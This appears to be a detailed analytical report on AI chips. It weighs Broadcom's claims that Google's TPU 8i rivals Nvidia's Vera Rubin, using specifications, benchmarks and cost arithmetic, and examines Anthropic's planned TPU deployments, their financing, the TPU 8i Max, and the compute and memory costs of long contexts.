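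Tan stood to gain from this comparison, because Broadcom competes with MediaTek for Google's future orders and he was speaking to analysts who advise investors on Broadcom's shares. His claim that MediaTek started earlier is plausible, since Laoyaoba described MediaTek's project in March 2025, but he gave no start date for either chip. Laoyaoba also reported that production at TSMC would begin in 2026, the year MediaTek's chip arrived.

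FUNDA reported that Zebrafish lost several months in the second half of 2025 because of a failed tape-out, but no other source confirms the failure. A tape-out is the point at which engineers send a finished layout to the factory. If the first chips do not work properly, the engineers have to find the fault, correct the layout and wait for another production run. A delay of several months could account for Broadcom's entire lead.

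Even if the tape-out failed, MediaTek was not necessarily at fault. Google designed the compute die, and FUNDA does not say which part failed. Counterpoint Research mentions changes to a TPU's input/output die, the part MediaTek designs, but does not identify the TPU or connect the changes to a delay. FUNDA describes the project as MediaTek's first AI chip of this kind, whereas Broadcom had helped Google make TPUs for about a decade. One failed tape-out on a first attempt would show inexperience more than a lasting lack of ability.

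The hardware gives Tan's argument some support. TPU 8i has more dies and memory stacks in its package than TPU 8t, so Broadcom finished what looks like the harder package first. But the companies did different amounts of the work, and neither has published how many of its chips pass testing or what delivery date Google asked for. MediaTek's chip could have been late, or Google could have scheduled it for the autumn.

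## Broadcom's claim that TPU 8i matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin

On the September call, Tan said of TPU 8i that "in performance, it is comparable, if not surpasses the Vera Rubin GPU", Nvidia's newest chip. StatementDog's transcript and Constellation Research both give this wording. He did not name a workload, measure or test. Later in the call he was more specific about Jalapeño, the OpenAI chip, citing OpenAI's statement that it beats Nvidia's previous generation in performance per watt, latency and throughput.

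Nvidia's Vera Rubin system combines the Rubin GPU with a CPU called Vera. The standard rack, the NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. By specifications, a single Rubin GPU is well ahead of a single TPU 8i. Tan's claim could still be true of cost, power use or very large installations, but nobody has published a test of both chips.

### Peak figures for the two chips

The table compares Google's figures for TPU 8i with those that Nvidia lists on its product page for the rack.

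| | TPU 8i | Rubin GPU | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4, with sparsity | – | 50 petaFLOPS | Rubin, 5 times TPU 8i's only FP4 figure |
| Peak FP4, without sparsity | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS | Rubin, 3.5 times |
| Peak FP8 | 5 to 10.1 petaFLOPS (unconfirmed) | 17.5 petaFLOPS | Rubin, 1.7 to 3.5 times |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | Equal |
| HBM bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s | Rubin, 2.2 times |
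| Bandwidth to other chips | 2,400 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s | Rubin, 1.25 times |
| Most chips joined by these links | 1,152 | 72 | TPU 8i, 16 times |

Nvidia labels the 50 petaFLOPS figure "sparse" and the 35 petaFLOPS figure "dense". In dense mode the chip performs every multiplication. In sparse mode it keeps two of every four neighbouring numbers and skips the others, which should be close to zero. For example, if four inputs are 0.9, 0.01, −0.6 and 0.02, and their weights are 2, 3, 1 and 4, the full sum is 1.8 + 0.03 − 0.6 + 0.08 = 1.31. If the chip keeps only 0.9 and −0.6, it gets 1.2 with half the multiplications.

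Rubin can make this selection while the model is running, a feature Nvidia calls adaptive compression. In attention, according to Nvidia's July post on Rubin's architecture, the chip computes the scores in full and then compresses them, so the next two steps handle fewer numbers. Operators have to switch sparsity on with a software flag, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia said at the conference that most models don't need retraining to use sparsity, and showed test scores close to those in dense mode.

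Vera Rubin's dense figure is the fairer comparison, because TPU 8i's 10.1 petaFLOPS is probably a dense figure too. Gupta and Mugazambi don't label it as sparse or dense, but they describe no sparsity feature.

Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing its answer. The model in the earlier example, with 50 gigabytes of active weights, can generate at most 384 tokens per second on one Rubin and 172 on one TPU 8i. Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin since July, when it was "up to" 22,000 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis had expected the first Rubins to ship at closer to 20,000, because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted. Comparisons that still use the old figure put Rubin's bandwidth at 2.6 times the TPU 8i's instead of 2.2.

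TPU 8i's memory is much closer to that of Nvidia's previous generation. In the July post, Nvidia described 22,000 gigabytes per second as 2.8 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its GB300 racks. Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth is therefore about 7,900 gigabytes per second, slightly below TPU 8i's. Blackwell Ultra also has 288 gigabytes of memory.

If Tan meant the peak speed of a single chip, he was wrong. Tom's Hardware concluded in April that the eighth-generation TPUs don't close the gap with Nvidia on raw specifications. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a doubled version of TPU 8i, called TPU 8i Max, which may come closer.

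### Where TPU 8i could match Rubin

#### Cost

TPU 8i has 45% of Rubin's memory bandwidth and 29% of its dense FP4 speed. It would offer more bandwidth per dollar than Rubin if it cost less than 45% as much, and more dense FP4 compute per dollar if it cost less than 29% as much. Google has not published a price for TPU 8i, and Nvidia asks Rubin buyers to contact its sales staff.

Tan said that Jalapeño does its work at half the cost of a GPU. If TPU 8i also cost half as much as a Rubin, its bandwidth per dollar would be about 90% of Rubin's, which fits the word "comparable", but its arithmetic per dollar would be only 58%. The result may also depend on the buyer, because Google pays Broadcom's price for the chip, while a cloud customer pays a rental rate that includes Google's margin.

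#### Power

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. This assumes a power-management system that Nvidia says makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. Without it, the same site might hold only about 28,600, at 3,500 watts each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial power rating of 2,300 watts for the GPU alone. That would leave only 200 watts per GPU for the other equipment, so the GPUs in the denser arrangement probably run below their full rating.

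| | TPU 8i at 1,200 W | Rubin at 2,500 W | Rubin at 3,500 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth per watt | 7.2 GB/s | 7.7 GB/s | 5.5 GB/s |
| Dense FP4 operations per second per watt | 8.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 10 trillion |

By this estimate, the two chips are comparable in bandwidth per watt, while Rubin leads in arithmetic per watt. The 1,200 watts for TPU 8i is a rough figure derived from Google's claim about performance per watt, and Nvidia's figures may include cooling that the TPU figure leaves out. The published numbers still support Tan's claim best if he meant bandwidth per watt, which matters to buyers whose data centres are short of power.

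#### Large groups of chips

Each Rubin GPU in an NVL72 rack can exchange 3,000 gigabytes per second with the others in the rack, but only 450 with GPUs in other racks. Each TPU 8i can exchange 2,400 gigabytes per second across a pod of 1,152 chips, so it has over five times Rubin's bandwidth per chip when a job needs more than 72 chips.

An NVL72 rack has 20,700 gigabytes of HBM, so few models need more than one rack to fit in memory. A larger group of chips helps mainly because each chip has fewer weights to read per token. But data in a TPU 8i pod may need up to seven hops between chips, while any GPU in an NVL72 rack can reach any other through one switch. Rubin could therefore respond faster when 72 chips are enough.

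A full TPU 8i pod has about seven times the total memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack, but it uses 16 times as many chips. An operator could instead buy 16 Rubin racks, which would have the same number of chips as the pod and more than twice its total memory bandwidth.

#### Models designed for the chip

Tan argued that a chip developed for a company's own language models will outperform any GPU. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google designed its eighth-generation TPUs with Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

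Some evidence suggests that a chip's performance depends on how well the model suits it. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the model runs poorly on TPUs. The same effect should help TPU 8i run Gemini, so it might beat Rubin on Gemini but lose on DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check this because Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights.

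Tan's rule does not always hold, however. Meta designed its Muse Spark Open model around GPUs, yet *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found Ironwood competitive on it in performance per dollar. Good software can evidently make up for part of a mismatch between a model and a chip.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about TPUs from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, five months before Tan's claim (*Jensen Huang*). Huang mainly argued that AI advances through new algorithms, such as new attention mechanisms and models that combine two methods of generating text, and that these are easier to invent on a chip that can run any kind of program. In his view, better manufacturing makes chips only about 25% faster a year, so gains of 10 or 100 times have to come from changing the computation itself.

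Huang also pointed to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs in every large cloud and in companies' own data centres can run CUDA programs. Developers who write for CUDA can use many machines, and the owners of those machines can rent them to customers in many industries.

Patel objected that most of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few very large companies, which can write their own low-level code. Huang replied that these companies still benefit from well-tested software, because a programmer who finds an error can usually assume it is in the new code. This argument is weaker against TPU 8i than against most custom chips, because Google has been writing software for TPUs for over a decade and needs the chip to run only its own models well. The argument is stronger for a cloud customer who uses many different models or expects to change them often.

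Google sells both kinds of chip. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026), a guide from a GPU rental company, reported in mid-November that Rubin systems were available but scarce at Google Cloud and three other providers. This supports Huang's claim of broad demand, but it doesn't show that Google considers TPU 8i slower, since many customers already have code that runs on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has also responded with test results. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Nvidia was the only company with results on every benchmark in the November round of MLPerf Training. Shan and colleagues report that after Ironwood did well in a SemiAnalysis test that autumn, Nvidia assigned engineers to work nights and weekends on getting a better result.

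### Test results for Rubin

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that sets the models, accuracy targets and time limits. Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Inference in September 2026. The table divides Nvidia's published results for DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, by the number of GPUs in each system.

| Minimum speed for each user | Rubin, tokens per second per GPU | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | Rubin's lead |
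|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,435 | 9,393 | 1.7 times |
| 12.5 tokens per second | 16,332 | 7,042 | 2.3 times |
| 66.7 tokens per second | 9,066 | 3,612 | 2.5 times |

Rubin's lead grows as the required speed rises, and at the highest speed it is close to the chip's advantage in memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a lead of up to 3.7 times, on a model that processes images as well as text. The Rubin entries are preview submissions, a category for systems not yet generally available.

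In November, Nvidia reported a much larger gain on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test based on the work of AI agents. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin, running the large Chinese model Kimi K3, had over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result.

| Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
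| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The GB300 system handled one request per GPU, while the Rubin system handled 32. Rubin's throughput per GPU was 28 times as high, although its memory is only about 2.4 times as fast. The hardware can hardly account for a gap that large, so differences in software and setup probably explain much of it. The result is therefore better evidence of Rubin's own performance than of its lead over the GB300.

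In its own test with DeepSeek R1, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia systems, measured up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on GB200, another Blackwell rack, at the same speed per user. The gap was largest in the middle of the range of speeds. CoreWeave has a commercial interest in the result, but it measured real hardware, whereas some of the gains on Nvidia's product page are projections.

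### Test results for TPUs

Google has skipped several rounds of MLPerf Inference. Its last TPU entry was Trillium in April 2025, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. It submitted no TPU that September and no Ironwood in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also noted. In the November round of MLPerf Training, Google (2026) published ten results, all on Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. TPU 8i is an inference chip, so it would have been an odd choice for that test.

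Ironwood does have independent inference results, from a benchmark called InferenceX. In September, SemiAnalysis reported up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in FP8. Shan and colleagues followed in November with AgentX, a version of the test with long sessions in which an AI agent takes many turns:

- On Qwen3.5, Ironwood in FP8 beat GB300 in FP8 at every speed and was level with GB300 in FP4. Nvidia's first attempt at a better FP4 result was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range.
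- On GLM-5.2, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three competing chips in FP8, two of them Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips were cheaper in FP4, but with some loss of accuracy.
- On Kimi K3, Ironwood was competitive with GB300 and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as four other systems.

These results make it plausible that a TPU with lower peak figures can compete on cost, but they are not direct evidence about TPU 8i. On 5 November, Shan and colleagues listed Ironwood and Rubin among the chips that InferenceX covers, but not TPU 8i.

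The two chips can be compared roughly and indirectly through Nvidia's GB300. On Kimi K3, Ironwood produced about as many tokens per dollar as GB300. If TPU 8i achieves the full 80% improvement that Google claims over Ironwood, it would produce 1.8 times as many tokens per dollar as GB300. At the highest speed in the DeepSeek R1 test, one Rubin matched the output of 2.5 GB300s. On these figures, TPU 8i would be cheaper per token than Rubin if a Rubin cost more than about 1.4 times as much per hour as a GB300.

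With the 28-fold gap from the Kimi K3 test, however, a Rubin could cost over 15 times as much as a GB300 and still be level with the TPU 8i. The calculation also uses Google's most favourable figure and combines results from different models. Tan's claim could still be true of cost, but this calculation can't show that it is.

### The measurement that would decide it

Nvidia calls cost per token the most important measure of the economics of inference, and SemiAnalysis's comparisons of Ironwood use its inverse, tokens per dollar. The calculation needs only two inputs:

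cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Nvidia gives a GB300 price of $2.65 per GPU-hour and a rate of 6,000 tokens per second per GPU, with each user receiving 116 tokens per second. That works out to 21.6 million tokens per hour, at about $0.12 per million. Ironwood's cost is higher, at $0.18 per million with 100 tokens per second per user, but the two figures come from benchmark rounds several months apart, and Nvidia's software had speculative decoding and separate prompt processing, which Ironwood's lacked.

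A fair test of TPU 8i and Rubin would run the same model on both, with the same prompt length, accuracy and speed per user. It would also use the price that an outside customer pays. The choice of model would still favour one side, so the best choice would be an open model that neither company helped to shape. Once Google Cloud rents out TPU 8i, a customer could run the whole test on both chips there. Rubin already has InferenceX results, but TPU 8i still has no published throughput or price.

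## Anthropic's planned five gigawatts of TPU 8i, and Google's supply agreement

Google was the first company to receive TPU 8i, and Anthropic is due to follow on a larger scale. Tan told analysts in September that he expected Anthropic to deploy five gigawatts of the chip in 2027, after one gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026. At roughly 1,200 watts per chip, five gigawatts is about 4.2 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs of all kinds from May to July 2026, a pace of 3.2 million a year.

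Tan saw a "clear line of sight" to another ten gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028. In StatementDog's transcript, an analyst asks whether that figure included Google's chips, and Tan replies that it was for Anthropic alone. He did not name the TPU generation. Under these plans, Anthropic would be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in both years.

### The agreement between Google and Broadcom

Broadcom disclosed two contracts with Google on 6 April 2026 in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom develops and supplies future generations of Google's TPUs. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, it supplies networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

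It is unclear whether that date applies to both contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* applied it to the TPUs as well, while Verdict mentioned it only for the components. "Up to" suggests that the term could be shorter. Broadcom gave no prices, quantities or chip names. By then, Broadcom was within four months of shipping TPU 8i, so the first contract probably matters most for that chip's successors.

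The agreement doesn't make Broadcom Google's only supplier. In June, Tan described Google's commitment as "very substantial in dollars", but said he fully expected Google to use other sources too, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. MediaTek was already working on TPU 8t.

In September, Tan put the planned deliveries at "multi-tens of billions of dollars of TPUs annually" over the next several years. This could mean as little as $20 billion a year. Google probably bought more than that in fiscal 2026, since HSBC forecast that it would account for about $33 billion of Broadcom's revenue that year. Sales could therefore stay flat or even fall and still fit Tan's description, although he said he expected Google's purchases to grow.

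Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked why Google was not taking more chips when it kept saying it was short of supply. Tan talked about Anthropic and OpenAI but did not explain Google's orders. Google's use of MediaTek is probably part of the reason. Google also rents TPUs to Anthropic through its cloud service, so some of the chips it buys serve Anthropic.

### How 3.5 gigawatts became five

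Broadcom also wrote in the April filing that Anthropic would gain access through Broadcom to a smaller amount, about 3.5 gigawatts, beginning in 2027. Anthropic (2026) announced the same agreement that day but gave its size only as "multiple gigawatts".

Anthropic used the figure of five gigawatts in late May, when it announced a funding round, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Tan used the figure a few days later.

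| Date in 2026 | Who | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts, as part of "multiple gigawatts" | Beginning in 2027 |
| 6 April | Anthropic | "Multiple gigawatts" | Starting in 2027 |
| Late May | Anthropic | Five gigawatts | – |
| 3 June | Tan | "Another five gigawatts" | Beginning in 2027 |
| 2 September | Tan | Another five gigawatts, all TPU 8i | In 2027 |

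Neither company has explained the difference. Adding the gigawatt of Ironwood for 2026 doesn't account for it, because the total is still only 4.5 gigawatts, and Tan counts the five gigawatts separately from Ironwood.

The 3.5 gigawatts was most likely only Broadcom's part of a larger total. Broadcom described it in April as part of what Anthropic had committed to, and Anthropic said the agreement also deepened its work with Google Cloud. Tan's June remark supports this, since he traced the five gigawatts to the April agreement and mentioned no later expansion. The other 1.5 gigawatts could be TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google.

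*Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus shows a $125.2 billion commitment to a five-year lease of TPUs. That is about $36 billion per gigawatt if the lease covers 3.5 gigawatts, or $25 billion if it covers five. The smaller capacity fits better, because investors put up $35 billion for the first gigawatt. However, Dina doesn't give the lease's size in gigawatts, and TPU 8i systems may cost a different amount from Ironwood systems.

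If this explanation is right, Broadcom still makes the chips for all five gigawatts but sells some of them to Google. Those chips could count towards both Anthropic's five gigawatts and Google's tens of billions of dollars.

The timing also changed, and this matters more for 2027. An agreement under which capacity starts to arrive in 2027 could take several years to complete, but in September Tan placed all five gigawatts in that year. He had said in June that more of Broadcom's 2027 shipments would come in the second half, so a delay of a few months could push a large part of them into 2028.

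Broadcom wrote in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its "continued commercial success". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Tan told analysts that each gigawatt could bring a company like Anthropic $30 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, the six gigawatts planned by the end of 2027 would bring in $180 billion a year, nearly four times the May figure. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so its total revenue would have to be higher still.

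### Revenue per gigawatt

Broadcom forecasts AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 (November 2026 to October 2027) and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. These totals cover all its AI customers and include networking equipment. They seem low for the number of gigawatts Tan listed.

Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen raised the problem in June, recalling that Broadcom had spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's five gigawatts would bring in $75 billion to $100 billion, and the roughly ten gigawatts that Broadcom planned to ship to all customers in 2027 would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would rise with each chip generation, as the chips gain more dies and memory. That increase would widen the gap.

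In September, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein used the forecast to calculate a rate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt for both 2027 and 2028, counting about ten gigawatts for the first year and 20 for the second. The table applies three rates to the plans for 2027. The third assumes that newer chips raise the figure.

| Revenue per gigawatt | Anthropic's 5 gigawatts | All 10 gigawatts | Gigawatts that $115 billion would cover |
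|---|---|---|---|
| $11–12 billion (Rasgon) | $55–60 billion | $110–120 billion | 9.6–10.5 |
| $15–20 billion (recalled by Buchalter) | $75–100 billion | $150–200 billion | 5.8–7.7 |
| $20–30 billion (scenario) | $100–150 billion | $200–300 billion | 3.8–5.8 |

Tan first told Rasgon that Broadcom expects customers to deploy "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts within the two fiscal years, because buildings have to be ready before chips can go into them. CRN quotes him as highly confident that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI chips over the two years, whether or not all 30 gigawatts are in place by then. If that revenue comes from fewer gigawatts, each gigawatt brings in more than Rasgon calculated.

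Tan then took the low figure as proof of his own argument that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs, saying Rasgon had "made my point exactly". In this second answer he accepted the $11 billion to $12 billion, though his first answer implied that it was too low.

Chip prices suggest that the first answer is closer to the truth. A gigawatt can power about 833,000 TPU 8i chips at 1,200 watts each. If each chip costs at least $12,000, Epoch AI's estimate for an Ironwood, the chips alone cost at least $10 billion. Tan expects networking to settle at around 30% of AI revenue, which would bring the total to about $14 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $115 billion would cover about eight of the ten gigawatts.

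This estimate is rough because the power draw and price of TPU 8i are guesses, OpenAI's and Meta's chips have their own prices, and Broadcom sells some of its networking equipment for use with other companies' processors.

Part of the drop from the older range may come from Broadcom selling chips instead of finished racks. Anthropic's first Ironwood order was for finished racks, but Tan told analysts in June that Broadcom's business was "all chips". A gigawatt of Ironwoods would bring in about $23 billion as racks at SemiAnalysis's price, or about $11 billion as bare chips at Epoch AI's estimate.

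Broadcom's fiscal calendar is also a small part of the explanation, because November and December 2027 fall in its fiscal 2028. If Broadcom shipped Anthropic's five gigawatts evenly through calendar 2027, about 0.8 gigawatts would ship in those two months, and more would if shipments were weighted towards the end of the year.

### Sites, power and parts

#### Data centres

Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it forecast, but that he worried about whether customers could deploy the chips on time. A site needs land, a power connection and a shell, which is the building before the computers go in.

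Epoch AI lists five data-centre projects for Anthropic's first gigawatt, ranging from 168 to 430 megawatts, with a combined capacity of 1,428 megawatts. Separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. Fluidstack rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google agreed to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Five more gigawatts would need another 17 or 18 sites of the same average size. Larger sites would reduce the number, but Epoch AI points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment is not interchangeable with an empty plot. Anthropic has said only that the vast majority of the new capacity will be in the United States.

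Customers have responded by ordering early. Broadcom took more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter ending 3 May, nearly three times what it shipped. Tan said that buyers now plan for power and buildings as well as wafers and memory, and that many of the orders were not for immediate delivery.

Arya also questioned how free Anthropic and OpenAI are to choose their chips. Both often depend on cloud companies for sites, and sometimes on businesses linked to Nvidia. Tan conceded that this was true in the short term, but expected both companies to run their own data centres eventually. In 2027, a site's owner or financier could therefore still prefer a different chip.

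#### Wafers, substrates and memory

Tan named leading-edge wafers, substrates and HBM as the limits on production. In June he said that Broadcom had secured enough wafers and HBM for 2026 and 2027 and was working on supply for the next two years. By September it had secured enough supply to meet its revenue forecasts through fiscal 2028, though not enough to meet all customer demand.

At 288 gigabytes per chip, 4.2 million TPU 8i chips need about 1.2 billion gigabytes of HBM, which would cost $12 billion to $24 billion at Epoch AI's usual range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Customers may also have trouble buying memory that Broadcom does not supply. CRN reports that this shortage can delay the deployment of Broadcom's products, presumably because every server needs ordinary memory for its host processors.

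Broadcom plans to start using its own plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027 to make substrates, the layered bases that connect packaged chips to their circuit boards. Tan said the plant would address a key part of the supply bottleneck, but he gave no production volume. Broadcom also expected its quarterly capital spending to more than double, to $1.4 billion, as it adds semiconductor capacity, some of it for lasers.

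### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic cannot pay for gigawatts of chips out of its current income, so deliveries also depend on outside money. The money for its gigawatt of Ironwood comes through a financing company called the AI XPV Platform. Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding* describes the platform as led by Apollo and backed by Blackstone's credit and insurance business. The platform aims to finance more than 20 gigawatts for customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028.

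In this first transaction, the financing company borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

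Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, about 70% of the total. Payments may lag behind deliveries, but this schedule suggests that the gigawatt Tan assigned to 2026 will not be complete until well into 2027. Delivering five more gigawatts by the end of that year would then require a much faster pace.

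Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, because investors had lent Anthropic so much when its revenue was far smaller. But the next step, five gigawatts, is several times larger and would cost $175 billion at $35 billion per gigawatt. If Broadcom backed it on the same terms, its maximum exposure would be $145 billion, more than two and a half years of Broadcom's free cash flow at its latest quarterly rate.

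An analyst asked in September whether each future gigawatt would carry a similar exposure. Thuener declined to give a maximum and said Broadcom would judge each deal separately. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) had reported in August that Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion in further financing for Anthropic and others. At $35 billion per gigawatt, $60 billion would pay for less than two gigawatts.

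Broadcom may also lend to Anthropic itself. On the September call, Thuener had told analysts that outside partners would finance the chips "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". But on 1 October, Reuters reported from Anthropic's prospectus that Broadcom had agreed to lend up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of the five-year lease. The loan would be made as notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another lender to provide the money.

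Rijo (2026) reported later that month, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, that Anthropic uses the notes to pay its chip rent and that their 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and the interest compounded annually, it would owe about $15.4 billion after five years, unless the notes had converted into shares.

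The loan mainly protects deliveries against a temporary cash shortage, because Anthropic could keep paying rent while its revenue caught up. It offers less protection in a crisis, because some defaults could make much of the lease fall due at once, and Anthropic could then make only limited use of the loan. Anthropic also warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's pricing could limit how much computing power Anthropic can buy.

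Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before listing its shares. The Associated Press reported that the company listed them on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, so Anthropic may now need less of the loan.

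## TPU 8i Max, TPU 8tx and the ninth generation

Some of the TPUs that Google and Anthropic receive from 2027 on may differ from the version Broadcom began shipping in the summer of 2026. On 9 November Google announced two more eighth-generation systems, TPU 8i Max for very long inputs and TPU 8tx for confidential data. Vahdat says Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

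Both systems reuse silicon Google already designed. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that ServeTheHome calls them new configurations of existing chips. Google says this lets it produce a specialised system in months instead of years.

### TPU 8i Max

TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google Cloud says the Max has double the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i but gives no absolute figures. The other entries in the table follow from the two-chip design.

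| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max | Basis for the Max figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 20.2 petaFLOPS | Google's "double" |
| HBM bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s | 17,202 GB/s | Google's "double" |
| On-chip SRAM | 384 MB | 768 MB | Google's "double" |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | probably 576 GB | Two chips with all their memory stacks |
| Power, with a share of the pod's equipment | roughly 1,200 W | roughly 2,400 W | Twice a rough estimate |

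Google's product page doesn't give the memory capacity of TPU 8i Max. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the capacity of the high-bandwidth memory doubles, which is likely. If the Max uses the same type of memory as TPU 8i, it needs 16 stacks to reach twice the bandwidth, and 16 stacks of the current size hold 576 gigabytes. Google could use smaller stacks, but that would make little sense in a product for long inputs.

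On these figures, one Max package has 58% of the dense FP4 speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPU and twice its memory. The package's memory bandwidth is about 90% of the 19,200 gigabytes per second that Nvidia now lists for Rubin, or 78% of the older figure of 22,000 that Tom's Hardware uses. Tom's Hardware concludes that the compute gap is closing, which is true per package, but each package uses two chips, so the comparison per dollar or per watt hardly changes. Tom's Hardware also suggests that doubling the bandwidth with a second chip may let Google delay its move to HBM4, the faster memory in Rubin.

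Google also says the Max fits twice the silicon into the same rack space, giving a data centre more computing power "per square foot and per watt". Doubling the density alone doesn't raise computing power per watt, because two chips draw about twice as much power as one. A site with 10 megawatts can run about 8,300 TPU 8i chips at 1,200 watts each, or about 4,200 Max packages at 2,400 watts each. The amount of silicon is about the same, but the Max packages need half as many racks. Shorter connections or shared equipment might save some power, but Google has not published a figure. The Max is most useful to an operator who is short of space but has spare power, and its racks will be harder to cool.

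### Why long contexts need compute and memory to grow together

Google developed the TPU 8i Max alongside its work on longer context windows for its Gemini models. A context window is the amount of material a model can consider at once. Gemini's is a million tokens, which Dotson equates to about 750,000 words or 1,500 pages. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*, names software engineering, mathematics and pharmaceutical research as fields that need longer windows.

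A long context slows the chip down. When the model reads the prompt, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. The KV cache also grows, so the chip reads more from memory for each token of the answer.

The earlier example had a model with 50 billion active weights, 80 layers and a cache of 163,840 bytes per token. Suppose each layer also has 64 attention heads that work with 128 numbers each, with groups of eight heads sharing the same keys and values. For each pair of tokens, a head multiplies and adds 128 numbers to score the match and another 128 to use the result, so the work across the model is:

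4 × 128 × 64 × 80 ≈ 2.6 million operations per pair

A prompt of a million tokens has about 500 billion pairs of tokens. The table also includes the work of multiplying by the weights, and assumes one chip running at its peak FP4 speed.

| Tokens in the context | KV cache | Operations to read the prompt | Shortest reading time, TPU 8i (Max) | Fastest writing speed, TPU 8i (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
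| 8,000 | 1.3 GB | 0.9 quadrillion | 0.09 s (0.04 s) | 168 tokens/s (335) |
| 100,000 | 16.4 GB | 23 quadrillion | 2.3 s (1.1 s) | 130 tokens/s (259) |
| 1,000,000 | 164 GB | 1,411 quadrillion | 140 s (70 s) | 40 tokens/s (80) |

When a model reads an 8,000-token prompt, attention adds about a tenth to the computation done with the weights. Attention takes as much computation as the weights at roughly 76,000 tokens, and 13 times as much at a million.

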